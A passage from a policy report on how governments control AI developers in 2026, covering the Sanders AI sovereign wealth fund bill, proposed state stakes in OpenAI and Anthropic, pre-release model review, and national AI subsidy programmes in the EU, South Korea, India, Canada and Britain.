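Critics answer that founders will leave sooner. Manus supports their view too, since it left China partly to escape existing rules. Zhou advises founders to plan from the start where research will take place, who will own the intellectual property and how key staff will move. If Beijing can claim any company whose value began in China, an ambitious founder is safest starting in Singapore or California before writing any code. The order therefore deters late departures but may encourage early ones, which are harder to count because the company never existed in China.

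Bloomberg raised the same concern about the travel limits, which could force engineers to choose earlier in their careers between staying and leaving. The limits could also discourage people from coming back. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said China had done very well at attracting talent home, "but it now seems these might be one way journeys". This is still a prediction, and better evidence would be a rise, after April 2026, in the share of Chinese founders who set up their first company abroad, or a fall in the number of researchers returning.

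In democracies the larger gap is recruitment. Early in 2026 OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the Austrian programmer who created the popular agent OpenClaw. Because OpenAI hired a person rather than buying a company, there was no takeover for any authority to review. China's travel approval rules can cover someone in his position. Most European governments could not copy them, because a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country. The protocol allows exceptions for national security, but a general list of valuable engineers who need approval to travel would be hard to defend in court.

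## Government shares in developers, and powers that need no shares

Screening can stop a foreign buyer from buying into a developer, but it gives the government no say in what the domestic owners do. Some American politicians want the government to own part of a developer, for a share of the profits or a voice in its decisions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 20 companies with a federal stake in June 2026, as Gioino reported in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (2026). By December it counted 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government has bought into chipmakers, mining companies and quantum-computing firms, but not yet into a leading AI developer.

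### Three kinds of holding

A passive stake gives the government a financial interest in a company but no say in how it is run. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for 9.9 per cent of its shares. The money comprised $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had won under the CHIPS Act but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a programme called Secure Enclave, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, as Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reports. A foreign investor with a stake on those terms would probably not have control under the CFIUS definition.

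The US government's 10 per cent stake in Intel was worth $36 billion in April, four times what it paid, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (2026). President Trump had influence over Intel before the government held any shares. Days before the deal he called for its chief executive to resign, and then, by his own account, he suggested the stake himself.

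A golden share lets a government veto named decisions, even if it owns almost none of the company's capital. The administration obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as part of approving the company's merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. In an AI developer, a golden share might cover a merger, a sale of the model weights or a move abroad. But a veto can only block decisions, so it could keep a research team from moving to Singapore but could not make the company hire more safety researchers.

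To direct a developer, a government needs enough votes to choose its directors. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the United States to have that many votes.

### How the Sanders bill would work

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, leaving the government with half of each company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that a company would have to issue new shares to pay the tax, because it could not use existing ones. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 for the government. The existing owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company.

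The government would receive the same mix of share classes as the existing owners, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes. In the hypothetical developer with 100 shares and 172 votes, the government would get eight ten-vote shares and 92 ordinary ones. The founders' portion of the votes would fall from 46.5 to 23.3 per cent.

Whenever the company later issued shares, including to staff, it would have to issue an equal number to the government. Suppose a developer with 100 private and 100 public shares wants to sell new investors a tenth of the company. It would have to sell them 25 shares and give the government 25 more. The government would still hold half of the 250 shares, but the original private owners' stake would fall from 50 to 40 per cent. This dilution matters because AI developers raise money often. If a company paid too little tax, it would have to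 give the government enough extra shares to raise the government's holding to 60 per cent.

The tax would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Treasury would adjust the compute threshold every year as training methods improved, which should keep it from becoming outdated as fixed thresholds do. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI work. That deadline looks unrealistic for Google or Microsoft. After China's order, Meta and Manus took about four months to separate, even though Meta had owned Manus for only four months when the order came.

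A developer could not easily escape by moving abroad, as Manus did when it left China. American tax law would generally still treat the new company as American if the developer's old shareholders owned more than half of it. The main exception is a company with substantial business in its new home country.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would appoint its members from lists submitted by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would elect as many directors to each board as its votes allowed. These directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and nobody could sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit. Half the votes would be enough to block any resolution and,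 because small shareholders often do not vote, usually enough to pass one.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people. It is less clear where the cash would come from. Large technology companies pay out far less than 5 per cent of their value in dividends, and developers that are still raising money generally pay none. The commission would therefore have to sell shares, which would reduce the public's votes, or Congress would have to find the money elsewhere.

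### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Sanders's bill has not become law. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called its passage unlikely under a Republican Congress. That Congress ends in early January, and Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill after that. Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections, which makes hearings more likely, but the president could still veto the bill.

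OpenAI has proposed a much smaller government stake. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested government shareholdings to Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company might give the government 5 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary and reported that OpenAI wanted other developers to give up similar stakes. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking this autumn, 5 per cent would be worth $70 billion.

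Even a gift of shares would probably need an act of Congress. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, explains in *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* that Congress would have to set up a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide how to spend the proceeds. The Intel deal needed no new law because the administration could convert CHIPS Act grants into shares, but it has no equivalent grants to convert at OpenAI.

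Trump has kept open the idea of government stakes in AI companies. On 5 June he told reporters that he had spoken to all the AI companies about a partnership with the public, which surprised some of the leading firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when TIME asked him in an autumn interview whether he would take stakes in the two companies, he answered "I might". At the start of December, officials told Semafor that he was considering a stake in Nvidia but had not yet raised it with the company.

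In July, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. In October, it instead promised 5 per cent of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a public benefit fund inside the company, according to ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026). The offer price for its stock exchange listing on 19 November valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Chong, in *IPO and beyond*, which would make the pledge worth about $75 billion. The fund gives the government no votes, and in October Anthropic had not yet explained who would run it.

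### Should the public own developers?

Sanders argues that the public should share in AI developers' wealth because they built their models on books, journalism, code and conversations that belong to everyone. Cato objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds on oil that the state already owned, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. The two sides disagree about whether training data give the public a property claim, but even if they do, the government would not necessarily need shareholder votes. Congress could tax AI companies' profits instead, and ordinary savers already own part of the industry. Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reports that some of the largest public pension plans stood to gain from Anthropic's listing.

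The case for control is that voting power would let the public stop harmful decisions before a regulator had to react to them. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) go further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that if investors conclude the business will never be profitable, the government should turn the research side into national laboratories and run the data centres like public water or power utilities. They reason that frontier models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and are so similar that competition keeps prices down, while Chinese developers give away models only a few months behind.

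The condition has not been met. Less than three months after the article appeared, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its listing, the largest on record. One good debut does not prove that a company will make lasting profits, and OpenAI has postponed its own listing. But the sum shows how expensive the plan would be, since it equals about two-fifths of the whole federal research budget, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion a year.

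The plan could also struggle to keep staff. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers on civil-service scales and let those who objected leave. If only the two companies had failed, Google and Meta could hire the researchers who made them worth saving. The plan is more plausible after a general collapse, when researchers would have fewer places to go. The government would also inherit both companies' dependence on rented compute.

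David Sacks, who stepped down as Trump's AI "czar" in March 2026 but still advises the White House, argues that a government with too much control over AI could use it to rewrite history, carry out mass surveillance and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sacks has money at stake, since his venture firm's portfolio includes SpaceX and many AI start-ups, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. The danger is still real, but it comes from control and hardly applies to a passive 5 per cent stake. Sanders's answer is the independent commission. The protection this offers would depend on presidents and courts respecting the limits on dismissing commissioners.

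The American Action Forum's main worry is competition. If the government had directors at every leading developer, it would have little reason to push any of them to beat the others. Its representatives could steer the whole industry, much as one person on the boards of two rivals could steer both, an arrangement US antitrust law forbids. The Sanders bill tries to prevent this by barring the commission from using its votes in any way that coordinates competitors' conduct. That clause might also rule out the most valuable use of the shares, because the commission would be coordinating competitors if it made OpenAI and Anthropic both hold back a dangerous type of model until each company's version passed the same tests.

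### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of a developer loses money when it restricts the developer's products, and the loss matters more when the stake is larger. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with a 5 per cent stake in the $1.4 trillion company would lose $7 billion, which is small beside the federal budget. If a new rule took a tenth off the value of every company in Sanders's fund, the fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's annual payment would fall by about $100. Officials could ignore the first loss, but the second would be much harder to ignore because voters would notice it.

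The events of 2026 offer only a weak test. In June, officials were discussing shares with Altman but still asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. They might have decided differently if the government had already owned a stake. A case without any shares gives better evidence of a conflict. In January the Commerce Department began requiring that the US government receive part of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026). The government earns that money only if it approves the exports, so its income depends on a decision it is supposed to make on security grounds.

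A government that held shares in only one developer would have a different bias. If it owned part of OpenAI but not Anthropic, it would gain by delaying Anthropic's next model. Equal stakes in both would remove that incentive, but the government would still have a reason to favour these companies over start-ups and publishers of open-weight models.

Quartz reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren worries the government would also feel bound to rescue a developer it partly owned. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but that clause would not stop Congress from paying for a rescue with other money.

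### Would foreign customers trust a state-owned supplier?

Quartz calls this the Huawei problem in reverse, after the Chinese equipment maker that Washington warned other countries against because of its ties to Beijing. But Huawei describes itself as owned by its employees, and Washington distrusted it largely because Chinese law could force it to cooperate with the state. Foreign customers already have a similar reason to worry about American developers, whether or not the government owns shares in them, as the June order against Anthropic showed.

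A passive American stake would add little to that worry, but a controlling one would add more, because a government with its own directors on the board could cut off a customer without issuing a public order. A provider under such control would also find it much harder to meet the EU's level 2, which requires proof that control from outside Europe cannot lead to disruption.

### Review before release

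On 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic order, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs agencies to design a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, which officials help to choose.

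Under its own terms, the order cannot be read as creating compulsory licences for new models. Trump had dropped a stricter version in May after a last-minute call from Sacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part.

So far the larger problem has been the power the government holds without shares. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it widely only after officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after the order against Anthropic no developer could treat such a request as optional. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, also objects that the administration finished the detailed framework in August but kept it secret. Outsiders cannot check whether,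 for example, officials have chosen one political party as a trusted partner and left out the other. The think tank's concern resembles Sacks's, except that the government gained this power without owning anything.

The Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S.5061), from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to give the NSA at least 21 days of access to each frontier model before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Developers would have to provide the weights and the software needed to run them. Officials could offer advice but could not block the release, even if they had not finished testing.

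The minimum fine for refusing access would be $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. A company that can raise $81 billion could easily afford that, although courts could impose more. The bill would also create another copy of each model's weights for thieves to target. King & Spalding thought in July that the bill was unlikely to pass before the session ends, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it in 2027.

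### Emergency production powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. A cloud company that received such an order might have to run the Pentagon's computing jobs ahead of OpenAI's. Congress must periodically renew the Act's main powers. The Trump administration has also used the Act to take stakes in companies, according to the American Action Forum.

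The Act works better for obtaining compute than for changing a model. A company can generally refuse an order for something it does not supply, so a developer could argue that a version without safeguards is a different product. Officials would reply that it is the same model with some filters removed, and the dispute would probably go to court.

### What shares would add

| Government's aim | Means without shares | What shares would add |
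|---|---|---|
| Examine a model before release | Voluntary review; compulsory access under S.5061 if it passes | Directors might hear of the model earlier; a passive holder would not |
| Stop a release | Export controls on foreign access; informal pressure | Government directors could help hold a model back from everyone |
| Get computing power first | Defense Production Act | A say in budgets, but mostly over rented chips |
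| Prevent a sale or a move abroad | Investment screening, for foreign buyers | A golden share could also cover domestic buyers and relocation |
| Share in the profits | Taxes; payments attached to export licences | Dividends and a rising share price |

Shares are a poor tool for examining models. Intel's largest shareholder has no right to its confidential information, whereas under Warner's bill the NSA would receive a developer's most valuable file without buying any shares. Shares are most useful for ordinary business decisions that no regulator reviews, such as how much to spend on safety research or which customers to serve first. But even without any Nvidia shares, the White House played an instrumental role in November in the return of the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to CBS News.

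Votes would also free a government from some legal limits. A government order needs a legal basis, and the people it harms can sue, as one of Anthropic's customers did in June. A shareholder can vote against a product without giving a reason. The Sanders bill would make the commission publish its votes every quarter, but it would also protect the government's directors from lawsuits over decisions that served the bill's goals. A developer would have much less protection against its own board than against a regulator it could challenge in court.

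## Subsidising domestic participation

Export orders and government-appointed directors only work on developers within a government's jurisdiction. Most states have no frontier developer, so they start by offering incentives. They give firms computing time, help pay for data centres, buy shares, promise to be customers, or offer cheaper power and faster permits. Because firms can refuse this support, the terms attached to it are easier to defend than a law. If the terms include domestic ownership, the subsidy becomes a mild control requirement.

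### Computing time, grants, shares and cheap power

Computing time is the easiest subsidy to provide, because a state can rent chips from companies and pass the time on to developers. India does this through the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about 10,000 crore rupees ($1.14 billion), according to Singh and Sengupta. By late 2025 the Indian government was offering more than 38,000 processors at an average of about 65 rupees (under $1) an hour each. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to train a national language model and allotted it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. At 65 rupees an hour, that time would cost about $13 million, or roughly 1 per cent of the mission's budget. CNAS reports that Sarvam's model and another called Param2 were shown at the Delhi AI summit in February 2026.

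The usual weakness of such schemes is their small scale. Sarvam's allotment was about 4 per cent of the size of a 100,000-chip frontier cluster. The EU's 19 subsidised "AI Factories" in 16 countries are a €2.6 billion investment, according to EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. The state may also pay for work that would have happened anyway. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, received government grants for its A.X K1 model but bought the chips itself, so it is hard to know how much difference the grants made.

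A capital grant pays part of the cost of building. In December 2024 Canada announced a sovereign compute strategy worth up to C$2 billion: up to C$700 million for commercial data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, and up to C$300 million to help smaller firms rent computing time. The first large award, up to C$240 million, went to the Toronto developer Cohere for capacity in an Ontario data centre that its American partner, CoreWeave, would run. The fund for smaller firms favours Canadian cloud services without excluding foreign ones. As first announced, it pays up to two-thirds of the bill for a Canadian service and up to half for a foreign one.

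Grants often fail because the government pays before it sees results. Unless the contract lets it reclaim the money, it can do little if the company sells the building or scales back its plans. Recipients take a risk too, as Intel found when the Trump administration turned Intel's unpaid grants into a government shareholding.

Public equity funds give the state a share of any success. Britain set up its Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies and help them get computing power. The main condition is that companies are based in Britain. A rule against foreign shareholders would exclude much of the field, because American venture funds own parts of many British start-ups. A small public stake cannot stop the other shareholders from selling the company to a foreign buyer, as DeepMind's owners did when Google bought it in 2014. To block such a sale,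 ministers would now use investment screening, which does not require them to own shares. An equity fund can also end up favouring safe companies that private investors would have backed, since those make its returns look good.

Cheaper power and faster permits cost the government budget little, and governments ask for little in return. A site that draws 150 megawatts all year uses about 1.3 million megawatt-hours, so a discount of €10 per megawatt-hour is worth about €13 million a year. If the government does not fund the discount, other electricity customers have to pay for it. Both measures benefit whoever builds the most, which in Europe could well be the American hyperscalers.

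### The EU's purchase of computing time in advance

A government can also promise to buy something that does not exist yet, so that a company can raise money to build it. Britain made a small promise of this kind in November 2025, when it offered up to £100 million to buy AI chips from British start-ups once the chips reach an agreed performance. The EU's call for "AI gigafactories", published on 30 July 2026, applies the idea to whole data centres.

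Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a consortium raises the money, builds the site and pays to run it. The site must be ready within 18 months of signature. The EU and the participating states then pay for a guaranteed share of its computing time for five years. The EU's payments may not exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states must at least match them.

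| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at opening, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Firm EU money per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site, if the next budget allows | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The seven sites would together have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 into China by the end of 2025.

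The 17 per cent cap will probably limit what large sites receive. A consortium would have to spend €5.9 billion on computing equipment to receive the full €1 billion, but EuroHPC JU estimates that a whole gigafactory costs €4–5 billion or more. A consortium that spent €5 billion on equipment alone could get at most €850 million from the EU.

The EU and the participating states would together spend at least €400 million in a large site's first phase. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, that would buy 200 million hours, or about 4,600 chips running continuously for five years. The site must have at least 40,000 chips, so the consortium would have to sell nearly nine-tenths of its capacity to other customers.

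The European Commission expects up to €10 billion from the EU and member states to attract at least €20 billion of private investment in AI gigafactories, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) says that only about €1 billion of the EU money is firm, with member states expected to match it. That makes about €2 billion of firm public money out of a planned total of €30 billion. The rest of the EU's share depends on a 2028 to 2034 budget that member states have not yet agreed.

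An advance purchase protects taxpayers well if a project collapses, because payments start only when the site works. It protects the builder less well, because a bank will lend against a signed contract but not against an "indicative" second phase. National funding has also been slow. In November the organisers moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December 2026. Early interest was wide, with an informal call bringing 77 proposals covering 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the European Commission.

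Only the coordinator of each consortium has to be controlled by EU companies or citizens. The specifications define control as decisive influence, including through a golden share or financial links. The coordinator must lead the project. The company that hosts the site must be established in the EU, and critical operations must take place in the EU. Other partners can come from any OECD country, including the United States. On its face, the rule would let foreign investors supply most of the capital as long as a European shareholder ran the project. A public governance body would have to approve any substantial change of ownership later.

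Large customers get even more freedom. A hyperscaler that rents part of a gigafactory may run that part itself, and the services it sells from there are exempt from the sovereignty conditions, although the site must still screen the end users. In March, EAIF (2026), a European AI industry group, had objected that giving hyperscalers access to publicly funded capacity would contradict the programme's purpose, which is partly to counterbalance them. It wanted priority for European users and prior approval for everyone else. The final rules require approval only for agreements with non-EU entities that raise security or strategic concerns. The organisers' reason is that a new site, with nine-tenths of its capacity to sell, needs big customers early, and few European customers are big enough.

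### South Korea's tournament for a national model

South Korea subsidises the training of models directly. In June 2025 its science ministry announced a competition to build a national foundation model, with a target of at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). The ministry chose five teams from 15 applicants: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to judge their models about every six months, drop the weakest team each time and concentrate support on the others until two remained.

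*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for investors, describes what the teams received in the first round. The government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver and gave them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news and broadcasts that all the teams could share. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, which only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the whole budget at about $350 million.

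The competition's strictest condition was that each team train its model's weights itself from scratch, though it could copy a foreign design. Naver broke this rule in the first round. Its model used encoders, the components that turn images and sound into data a language model can process, from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. The ministry disqualified it even though it had scored well. "Retraining from scratch is the minimum condition for independence," said the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, in The Korea Herald's *Korea's sovereign AI push stumbles over 'from scratch' rule*.

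Naver replied that it had built the core of the model itself and could replace the encoders at any time. Researchers told the newspaper that reusing open components is normal practice, and some observers wondered whether American encoders would have caused the same trouble. The rule protects against later changes to a foreign licence, but an encoder already on a Korean server would have kept working, so disqualification was a heavy penalty for a small dependence. According to Kan and colleagues, the ministry also clarified the rule only after the teams had submitted their models.

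The ministry filled the gap with Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff. Motif's new model then scored highest among the four remaining teams on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, but the ministry eliminated Motif in August 2026. Motif asked for the detailed scores, which Kim (2026) reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

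| | Benchmarks (of 40) | Expert review (of 35) | User tests (of 25) | Total | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 35.0 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 37.4 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 31.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 47.4 |

The user tests decided the outcome. Without them, Motif would have finished second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage. Forty-nine heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public tried each team's website and rated it from 1 to 5. Motif complains that users who knew who had made each model may have favoured famous companies, and Kan and colleagues confirm that the testing was not blind. The ratings may still reflect real differences, since a model can do well on coding tasks and be unpleasant to talk to. The ministry wanted models that Korean companies and offices would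 use.

The scoring method also shrank Motif's lead. The ministry converted the Intelligence Index from a 100-point scale to a 25-point scale, so a 16-point lead over LG became four points, while LG gained almost five points from the user tests.

### How the subsidised models compare with the frontier

Korea's remaining teams are a long way from the 95 per cent target. In the same month, Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 53. Motif reached 89 per cent of that score, Upstage 71 per cent, SK Telecom 66 per cent and LG 58 per cent. Ratios of index scores are a rough guide, and the index does not measure Korean-language ability, but this comparison favours the Korean teams because it leaves out the best closed models.

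Qwen's score is the more uncomfortable one for a subsidised developer, because Alibaba gives the model away and it scored higher than all four Korean entries, including Motif's, which has 314 billion weights. Qwen's model has 27 billion weights, which at one byte each take up a third of the memory of a single H100.

Even so, Money Today (2026) reported that two Korean models, Motif's and Upstage's Solar Pro 4, had the highest scores of any from outside the United States and China. Kan and colleagues rate Motif's model above the best American open-weight models of the time and estimate that its computing, including experiments, cost about $15 million at current prices. That figure excludes salaries and the public data, and Motif could learn from methods that richer developers had published. Nevertheless, it shows that a competent team can approach the open-weight leaders for a sum that most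 governments could afford.

The ministry has concluded that this is not enough. In March 2027, a month after it names the two winners of the first competition, it plans to start a separate frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says the two programmes serve different needs, because much of industry wants cheap, secure and specialised models rather than the largest ones.

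The other programmes have produced fewer results so far. Of the national models that CNAS counts as trained from scratch, about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, under a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. The EU's sites do not exist yet. Canada, Britain and India can point mostly to computing capacity and companies that have received support, which measure what governments paid for rather than what anyone achieved with it. Singh and Sengupta, of the consultancy Accenture, think India risks building "sovereign inputs" without securing sovereign outcomes, partly because it has no coordinated way to update, correct and monitor models after launch.

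### What the programmes require of owners

| Programme | Main instruments | Public money | Condition on ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Advance purchase | €2 billion firm, up to €10 billion planned | EU control of the coordinator, not of other partners or customers |
| South Korea's model competition | Computing time, data, recruitment | About $350 million | The main test is the origin of the weights |
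| IndiaAI Mission | Computing time | About $1.14 billion | Indian firms; foreign shareholders allowed |
| Canada's compute strategy | Grants, computing time | Up to C$2 billion | Canadian recipients; a better rate for Canadian clouds |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit | Shares, computing time | Up to £500 million | A British base |

None of the five caps foreign shareholdings the way the French cloud label does. Sarvam had American venture funds among its shareholders when India selected it. The EU comes closest to a control requirement, because a consortium without a European leader cannot bid.

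An unwritten limit on foreign ownership can be stricter than a written one. Kan and colleagues heard that some of the expert reviewers in Korea's competition worried that foreign investors could take Motif's technology abroad. If this affected their scores, Motif lost points for its foreign shareholders even though the competition published no cap on foreign ownership. The worry was odd, because the competition required teams to publish their models. Kan and colleagues think Motif may now have to leave Korea to find money and chips, which would cause the loss the reviewers feared.

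### Foreign partners in national projects

CNAS's Sovereign AI Index is the broadest evidence on what subsidies achieve. Governments are starting more projects. A count published by Lawfare rose from roughly 40 in 2024 to nearly 130 by January 2026, and the CNAS index has since passed 180. In the index's first edition, in April 2026, 69 per cent of the infrastructure and model projects had a disclosed foreign partner. The share fell to 63 per cent in the August update because about half of the projects added since January had no disclosed foreign partner. CNAS finds that American companies are involved in four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner, or about half of all the projects.

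The fall may mean that governments are relying more on their own firms, but some new projects may not have announced their suppliers. Nvidia's chips were in 52 per cent of infrastructure projects in the figure that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) quoted in June, and in 45 per cent by August. This fall is also hard to interpret, because a project that has not yet chosen its chips counts as one without Nvidia.

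Many national model projects depend on foreign weights. Of the 25 projects that disclose which existing model they adapted, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models, which were rarely used before 2025, are now used in projects in six countries. The number of projects that train from scratch has more than doubled since the end of 2024, to 21. CNAS attributes the increase to fear of being cut off.

Investment is far more geographically concentrated than projects are. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the ten largest spenders, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. CNAS cautions that its totals mix announcements with money already spent, so actual spending is lower. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many national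 efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise.

### Foreign chip makers, weak winners and permanent support

Critics are largely right that the cash from subsidies for domestic AI ends up with foreign chip makers. Whether a state gives a grant, rents chips or buys computing time in advance, someone has to buy processors, and Nvidia usually sells them. Kan and colleagues call Nvidia the largest supporter of sovereign AI, because national projects give it customers beyond a few large American companies that are designing their own chips. The EU call asks consortia to run a European-controlled software stack within four years of opening, but it only encourages them to use European chips.

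Money spent on foreign machines goes abroad, but the machines stay in the country. A state that rents access to an American model also sends money abroad every month, and it has nothing to keep if the service stops. This argument for subsidies is weaker when an American company also runs the machines, as in Cohere's Ontario data centre.

Korea gives critics their best evidence that officials choose badly. In two rounds, its competition removed a team that had scored well and then the team with the strongest independent benchmark result. Both decisions followed from the ministry's criteria, which covered more than ability. Expert reviewers gave up to 15 of their 35 points for a team's wider impact and its plans to contribute, which large companies with thousands of business customers probably find easier to show. Blind user tests would have removed one doubt at almost no cost. Private investors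 can make the same mistakes, but other investors can correct them, while a firm that loses the only national competition has no other to enter. Korea could have limited the damage by letting Motif keep some computing time after it lost.

Subsidies are also hard to stop. A tournament should help because it ends support for one team after another, but Korea planned a programme ten times as large before its first competition had finished. Lee reports that the government is considering incentives for finalists who join the new programme. The frontier keeps moving, so a programme that promises to keep up with it has no natural end. Lee quotes Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, who wants the ministry to say what the new model is for and how long it should take, and warns against paying twice for the same datasets. The EU's contracts are easier to end because the payments stop after five years,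 though the sites could still ask for more when their chips are old.

### Deploying models instead of training them

Many of these problems come from trying to train a leading model, and some researchers think most states should not try. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a small or middle power can realistically control where models run, who operates them, which data they use and what rules apply, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. On this view, public money should go to servers, staff and adapted open-weight models for hospitals, courts and companies.

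The August scores support them. A Korean ministry running Qwen on a single server would have had a higher-scoring model than any its government had paid for. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University similarly says of the two Korean programmes that, whatever the policy, companies and public bodies will choose a better model over the national one once it exists. A subsidised model gives a country very little control if nobody uses it.

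Singh and Sengupta's planning model helps to show where the next rupee should go. In it, a country's control over its models rises with spending on models, and also with the product of its data capacity D and its compute capacity C, both measured from 0 to 1. The gain from extra spending on compute is then proportional to

w_C + w_M·θ·D

where w_C and w_M are the weights the government gives to compute and to models, and θ measures how much data and compute help each other. If both weights are 0.25 and θ is 0.5, the gain is 0.25 for a country with no usable data and 0.35 for one with D at 0.8, or 40 per cent more. Chips are worth more to a country that has already organised its medical records or collected text in its own languages. Governments seem to be doing the reverse. In the first half of 2026, 80 per cent of new projects in the CNAS index were for infrastructure and 5 per cent for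 data, although a data project may need less money.

Countries that only deploy models depend on someone else's next release, which is the case for training their own. Kan and colleagues add that open-weight licences are getting stricter. For example, a company that earns more than $20 million a year from selling access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can offer Kimi K3. If the releases stopped, a country whose engineers had only installed models would have to learn to train them after losing its supply of new ones. Motif's $15 million is a cheap way to keep that skill, and the model does not have to match the frontier.

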